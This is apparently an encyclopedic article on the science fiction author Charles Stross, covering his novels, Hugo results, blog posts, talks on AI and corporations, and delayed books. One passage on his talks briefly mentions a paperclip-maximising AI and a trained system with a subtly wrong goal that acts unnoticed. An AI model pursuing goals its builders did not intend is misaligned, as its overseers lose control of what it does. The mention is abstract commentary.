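Stross picked some of them up in the Empire Games trilogy, which opens 17 years later. He told Locus in 2016 that it was his "big fat post-Edward Snowden surveillance state techno thriller in parallel universes". (Snowden, a contractor, exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013.) Stross expected to finish in January 2019, but the last volume, *Invisible Sun*, did not appear until 2021.

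### *Halting State* and *Rule 34*

*Halting State* (2007) takes place in 2017, in a Scotland that has been independent for five years. A band of orcs with a dragon robs the central bank of an online game, and the company that runs the game calls the Edinburgh police. The investigation leads to a real intelligence operation in which players unknowingly work for spies.

Stross tells the story in the second person, as "you", through three characters. This suits a book about gaming, because early text-based computer games addressed the player in the same way. But the reviewer for Strange Horizons, an online magazine, thought the device gave no more immediacy than a first-person narrative and found that reading it became "a bit of a chore". SF Encyclopedia calls it distracting.

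Stross used the second person again in *Rule 34* (2011), named after an internet saying that there is pornography of everything. An Edinburgh police unit that monitors strange online crazes investigates a series of bizarre murders, which turn out to be caused by anti-spam software.

Stross planned a third *Halting State* novel, *The Lambda Functionary*, but cancelled it in December 2013, just after documents leaked by Snowden showed that the NSA really was sending agents into online games. In a blog post quoted in Giant Freakin Robot's *Author Charlie Stross Says The NSA Rendered His Next Halting State Novel Moot*, he wrote that almost everything in *Halting State* had happened except Scottish independence and code-breaking by quantum computer. Scotland was due to vote on independence in September 2014, and he saw "simply no point" in starting another book about its near future before he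 knew the result. He put his ideas about surveillance into Empire Games, where he could invent the countries.

### Robots, debt and single novels

The narrator of *Saturn's Children* (2008) is Freya, a robot built to be a human's lover. Humanity is extinct, and she begins the story drunk on battery acid above the clouds of Venus, on the 200th anniversary of "the final extinction of my One True Love". The robots who inherited the solar system have a built-in duty to obey people, which they have used to enslave one another. Anyone who recreated a human being could command them all. Stross acknowledges a debt to Robert A. Heinlein's *Friday* (1982), whose heroine is also an artificial woman.

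*Neptune's Brood* (2013), set in the same universe thousands of years later, is a novel about interstellar finance. Founding a colony costs so much that the settlers start out deep in debt, which they can pay off only by founding colonies of their own. They use "slow money", which becomes valid only after an exchange of signed messages with a bank in another star system. The exchange takes three messages, each travelling at the speed of light, so a payment over ten light years takes about thirty years. Money that moves so slowly should be safe from panics and speculation. The plot concerns a fraud that uses a fake colony to get round the safeguards.

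*Glasshouse* (2006) is about a man who has lost his memory and wakes up in a woman's body, inside an experiment that recreates the late 20th century. The organisers have only patchy records of the period, and they enforce its sexism and religion as they understand them. *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), which Stross wrote with the Canadian novelist Cory Doctorow, is a comedy about a Welsh technophobe called up for jury service. The jury must decide which inventions Earth should accept from the uploaded minds that have left it. The book is a fix-up of two earlier novellas and a new one.

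Stross published at least one new novel every year from 2003 to 2018, and two or more in several of those years. SF Encyclopedia praises the best of them but says that some "feel all too visibly spun out to their required length", and that his "astonishing rate of production" may blunt the effect of his work.

### Awards

| Award | Result | Works and years |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo, Best Novella | Won | "The Concrete Jungle" (2005), "Palimpsest" (2010), "Equoid" (2014) |
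| Hugo, Best Novel | Finalist | *Singularity Sky* (2004), *Iron Sunrise* (2005), *Accelerando* (2006), *Glasshouse* (2007), *Halting State* (2008), *Saturn's Children* (2009), *Neptune's Brood* (2014) |
| Hugo, Best Series | Finalist | The Laundry Files (2019), The Merchant Princes (2022) |
| Locus Award | Won | *Accelerando* (2006, science fiction novel), *Missile Gap* (2007, novella), *The Apocalypse Codex* (2013, fantasy novel) |
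| Prometheus Award | Won | *Glasshouse* (2007) |

Stross was a Best Novel finalist six years running, from 2004 to 2009, and never won. The Hugo Awards' *2005 Hugo Awards* lists both his "The Concrete Jungle" and his "Elector", one of the *Accelerando* stories, among the five finalists for Best Novella.

"Palimpsest" takes its name from a manuscript that someone has scraped clean and written over. Its hero joins the Stasis, an organisation that uses time travel to resettle Earth whenever humanity dies out and to rewrite history. To get in, he has to murder his own grandfather. Variety SF's *Hugo Awards 2010* (2010) criticised the story as "a confused jumble of ideas", with enough of them for two dozen stories.

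Hugo voters rank the finalists, and the counters repeatedly eliminate the last-placed work and pass its ballots to each voter's next choice. According to The Hugo Awards' *2010 Hugo Awards*, "Palimpsest" had 146 first preferences, behind the 157 for John Scalzi's *The God Engines*. With three stories left, it trailed Kage Baker's *The Women of Nell Gwynne's* by 19 votes, but it gained more votes when the third-placed story was eliminated and won by 333 to 322.

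"Equoid" is a Laundry story in which unicorns are real and extremely unpleasant. It won Stross his third Hugo in London on 17 August 2014, the same night *Neptune's Brood* lost Best Novel to Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice*. Some biographies give the wrong year for this award, and others omit it. The author's note under Stross's 2017 article credits him with two Hugos, although the article mentions the win for "Equoid".

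*The Revolution Business* (2009) and *The Annihilation Score* were finalists for the Libertarian Futurist Society's Prometheus Award, though some lists wrongly include them among his Hugo finalists.

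## The blog, the talks and the books in progress

### Charlie's Diary

Charlie's Diary, Stross's blog at antipope.org, goes back to the early 2000s. Its description credits it to Stross "and occasional guests". The guests, usually other writers, have included the fantasy novelist Judith Tarr and the film-maker Hugh Hancock. Stross himself posted only about fifteen entries between April 2025 and mid-January 2026. In August 2025 he told his readers that they would surely prefer two new space operas to "five or six extra blog entries".

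A single post often draws hundreds of comments, and many of the regular commenters have technical jobs. Stross sometimes asks them for information. In December 2025 he asked for recommendations of new webcomics because he found online search "pretty much useless". When he is too busy or unwell to post, he tells the commenters to talk among themselves.

Many posts explain how publishing works. When he announced *The Regicide Report*, he said that its American publisher, Tor.com, sells ebooks without DRM, the software locks that stop buyers from copying a file, while the owner of his British publisher insists on them. He also directs readers to an Edinburgh bookshop for signed copies. In November 2025 he warned that the shop had stopped shipping books to the United States because its owner could not afford the losses if customers refused to pay the new import duties.

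Stross usually waits for a novel's paperback before he publishes a "crib sheet", a spoiler-filled account of how he wrote it. In the one for *A Conventional Boy*, from July 2025, he says he began the book in 2009 as a story of at most 16,000 words and picked it up again in 2022, when it grew to 40,000. He had Covid twice while writing it, and the "brain fog" that followed made it hard to hold a complicated plot in his head, so he kept to two strands and some flashbacks. His editor then asked for more about the hero's life in the camp where the Laundry holds him, which brought the book to 53,000 words. That was too short to sell alone, so the publisher added two older stories and an essay on the panic over Dungeons & Dragons.

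In the crib sheet, Stross explains why a new hardcover contained old stories, names the earlier novels in which the hero appears, and says he needed to establish the character before *The Regicide Report*. He ends with links to shops. The crib sheet came out six months before that novel, so it was an advertisement as well as a memoir.

The blog also covers technology and politics. A Strange Horizons reviewer wrote that Stross "frequently and articulately tackles" the surveillance state there. In 2007, the year *Halting State* was published, he wrote about advertisers who had littered World of Warcraft with corpses. He said the news item contained "thirty years' worth of future shock" and was a warning to anyone trying to write plausible futures, a comment that the software developer Simon Willison saved. Stross reached the same conclusion about his own work in 2013, when he cancelled the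 third *Halting State* book.

*Welcome to the Madhouse*, a post from late November 2026, starts with the news that American regulators had authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, and ends with a story. Stross assumes that one rocket could carry 50 satellites and that each would last five years. Keeping a million in orbit would then take 20,000 launches every five years, or 11 a day. The rockets would need about 5 million tonnes of methane a year, little more than 1% of what human activity already releases. Making their liquid oxygen would take 3.3 terawatt-hours of electricity. He calls that over 1.5% of British consumption, but on his own figure of 260 terawatt-hours it is nearer 1.3%. The error does not affect his conclusion that the launches are feasible, at about $8 billion a year.

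To explain why anyone would want to do it now, a commenter named Guy Rixon had suggested that somebody who believed in uploading minds had received bad news from a doctor. Stross turned the joke into a sketch set in 2037, in which an uploaded Donald Trump governs from orbit and the satellites have made the night sky so bright that owls are endangered.

He introduced the sketch by saying that everything he had forecast over the past several years "has come true, only worse", but his own posts contradict this. In October 2025 he admitted that he had been "wrong repeatedly" about solar power. He had expected it to benefit mostly tropical countries, but panels became cheap enough for Germany to replace coal with them. In April 2025 he wrote that the generative AI bubble already seemed to be collapsing.

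Stross was still announcing the collapse in November 2026, when he wrote from a literary festival in Madrid that "the big tent is deflating". He took the troubles of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a sign of this. He also pointed to circular financing, in which Nvidia invests in companies that then buy its chips. This is a real weakness, because such sales depend partly on Nvidia's own money. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026), and the board soon reinstated Huang. A crash may still come, but it was not under way when Stross first reported it.

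### Slow AIs and the Torment Nexus

Stross often posts the texts of his talks on the blog. The best known is "Dude, you broke the Future!", a keynote at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference, in Leipzig in December 2017. In the abstract, reprinted in Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017), he says science fiction writers get the future wrong because they look at "the shiny surface of new technologies" and do not ask how people will use them. He put the text online in January 2018, and it was read well beyond his usual readership, including on a forum for families of gifted children, where a user called arlen1 recommended it.

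The talk describes corporations as "slow AIs". Stross started from a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which eventually turns everything into them, including people. He argued that companies are already something like this, because they are artificial persons in law, have goals that no individual employee chose, and harm people if doing so is profitable. Companies have existed for centuries, so their history should show how machines with narrow goals will behave and how well laws restrain them. As an example of the harm, he cited internet businesses that depend on advertising and therefore need to hold their users' attention. A month before the talk, he had said that a start-up's technology for making apps addictive through machine learning was "so unethical it needs to be criminalized globally", though he added that he does not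 generally favour bans.

The comparison works for goals but not for abilities. A company's staff do its thinking, at the speed of meetings, and they can refuse an order or talk to a journalist. People who worry about advanced AI mainly fear a system that is cleverer and faster than any group of humans and does not need their cooperation, and the history of the East India Company is of little help in understanding such a system.

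In December 2019 Stross returned to the subject in a keynote at the University of Edinburgh, "Artificial Intelligence: Threat or Menace?". He worried less about machines with a will of their own than about how people would use them, for example to automate surveillance or to hide prejudice behind a computer's decision. This focus leaves out harm that nobody intends. If training gives a system a slightly different goal from the one its builders wanted, well-meaning owners may not notice until it acts.

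In November 2023 he told an audience in Stuttgart that science fiction was part of the problem. The talk's title, "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus", comes from an internet joke about a company that proudly builds a device that a novel had warned against. Stross argued that technology billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos grew up on American science fiction and now mistake it for a plan. Its writers were entertainers who needed exciting plots, and many of them took for granted the politics of the frontier, in which bold men claim empty land. Colonies on Mars and uploaded minds suited those plots, he said, but nobody had checked whether they were good ideas.

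It is hard to tell how much the novels influenced the billionaires. Millions of people read the same books and did not start rocket companies, and cheap satellite launches make commercial sense even to someone who has never read them. Stross has better support for his claim that the billionaires use the vocabulary of science fiction to explain their plans, since they say so themselves.

### Barnum's Law of CEOs

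On 9 December 2025 Stross published "Barnum's Law of CEOs", named after the showman P. T. Barnum, who supposedly said that a sucker is born every minute. In it he asks why executives order staff to use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when the tools seem to make programmers slower.

Stross argues that in a well-run company, the people closest to the work make most decisions and only the disputes they cannot settle reach the top, so the chief executive spends much of the day listening to arguments and choosing between them. (He credits this account to a management book by Gordon Moore of Intel, but probably means the famous one by Moore's colleague Andrew Grove.) Language models are very good at producing plausible arguments. Stross suggests that executives judge the models by this ability, mistake them for intelligence, and assume that what helps at the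 top must help everyone below.

He offers this as a hypothesis and supports it with two sets of figures. One comes from an online survey of about 7,000 professionals in six countries, in which 87% of executives said they used AI at work, against 57% of managers and 27% of other employees. A company that sells personnel software commissioned the survey. The gap fits his theory, but it would also appear if executives had more work that suits the tools, such as summarising reports and drafting messages. Plausibility also cannot be the only reason programmers like the tools, because they find out whether the code works when they run it.

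The other figure comes from a trial that METR, a research group that tests AI systems, published in July 2025. Developers using AI worked 19% slower but believed they were 20% faster. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI tools from early 2025.

METR reported on a second round in February 2026, two months after Stross's post. Developers who had taken part before now needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were consistent with no gain. METR thought they probably understated the benefit, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. The slowdown Stross set out to explain had therefore probably disappeared within a year. His idea about why executives overrate the tools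 could still be right, since they can overrate tools that are useful.

### Leaving the Laundry

In a post of 26 November 2025, Stross said he had needed to "change course" after the American election of November 2024. Readers were writing to say they now enjoyed the New Management books as happy escapism, because the characters, including the monster in charge, are at least competent. But the monster wins in those books, and he did not want to explore that any further. He calls himself a popular entertainer and thinks people in bad times want adventures with some humour. He is too pessimistic to write utopias, but he can write space operas in which "absolutely horrible people are viciously mocked" and the heroes may hope for a happy ending.

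He also had a commercial reason. Two months earlier he had written that the Laundry Files was "in trouble", because few readers would want to escape into a present even grimmer than their own.

The election explains why Stross did not carry on, but he had already planned to end the main story. According to his 2026 crib sheet for *The Regicide Report*, he had been working towards that ending since the third book, published in 2010. He had also put aside a half-written New Management novella in mid-2024, before the election.

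In January 2026 he said that any further Laundry novels would probably be set in the 2020s, after another agency has replaced the Laundry. Most of the series' short stories have never appeared in a paper edition. He mentioned a possible collection, perhaps including the unfinished novella, but "not this year or next". The later crib sheet says only that a collection may eventually appear.

The change is a financial risk. For the first time in about two decades he had no contract, except for the British edition of one unfinished book. He described spending two or three years' work on the new novels as "a huge gamble". Most of his income comes from sales in foreign currency. He no longer feels safe visiting the United States, so he planned to skip the 2026 World Science Fiction Convention there and appear at conventions in Birmingham, Glasgow and Berlin instead. He hopes to attend the 2027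 convention in Montreal.

### *Starter Pack* and *Ghost Engine*

Stross began *Ghost Engine* in 2015 as a tribute to the Scottish author Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels depict a rich and peaceful galactic civilisation. According to Risingshadow's synopsis, it is set about 670,000 years from now, when humanity has split into many subspecies and spread through the neighbouring galaxies. A secretive organisation called the Authority controls the artificial wormholes that make this travel possible, and many people and AIs want to break its monopoly.

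The AIs may date from an earlier draft, because in November 2025 Stross said the setting has no general AI, singularity or mind uploading. He developed the setting from the time-travel technology of "Palimpsest". The book is partly an answer to his own *Accelerando*, which SF Encyclopedia calls "one of the most memorable works of the decade". Stross wants to attack the beliefs about AI and immortality that he explored there, which he thinks have since become something close to a religion in the technology industry.

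By April 2025 he was 80% of the way through a third version, with about 20,000 words left and no satisfactory ending. He set it aside and started another novel, *Starter Pack*, which grew out of a throwaway idea in the first sentence of *Ghost Engine*. He wrote it without a publisher's contract, as a homage to Harry Harrison's *The Stainless Steel Rat*, a comic series about an interstellar thief. It began as a joke about putting that thief through the plot of an *isekai*, a Japanese genre in which somebody lands in another world. Stross describes the book as "three heist capers in a trench-coat", set in a horrible galactic empire.

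He had written two chapters by 11 April, nearly 40% of the draft by mid-May and 70% by early June. Then he slowed down. Cataracts in both eyes had made reading and screen work tiring, and he was using his writing program at 220% magnification. A surgeon operated on one eye in August, which left him needing new glasses. He finished the first draft in September, at 116,500 words, and his agent suggested ways to make it more commercial. In January 2026 he was working on the final draft and waiting for surgery on the other eye.

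Stross lost some months of 2025 to poor eyesight, but that doesn't explain why *Ghost Engine* has taken ten years, since he wrote a complete draft of a different novel in under six months while his sight was getting worse. The ending had been a problem for longer, and in November 2025 he had to rethink it again. To fix it, he announced in January 2026 that he would replace the main characters with the thieves from *Starter Pack*. In August 2025 he had said that the two books shared no characters and were set thousands of years apart, so the change means rebuilding much of the story.

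Booksellers' release dates have slipped with the rewrites. LoveReading's *Ghost Engine* listed a 400-page hardback from Orbit for 14 March 2024. Lehmanns' *Ghost Engine*, a Swiss bookshop's page, lists the same edition for about May 2027. That agrees with Stross's warning in January 2026 not to expect either novel before 2027. But *The Regicide Report* took about eight months to get from copy-editing to the shops, partly because two publishers had to release it together. At that pace, a book for May 2027 would have needed a finished text by September 2026. In November 2026 Stross was still working on a novel, which he did not name, and no sale of *Starter Pack* had come to light by early December.
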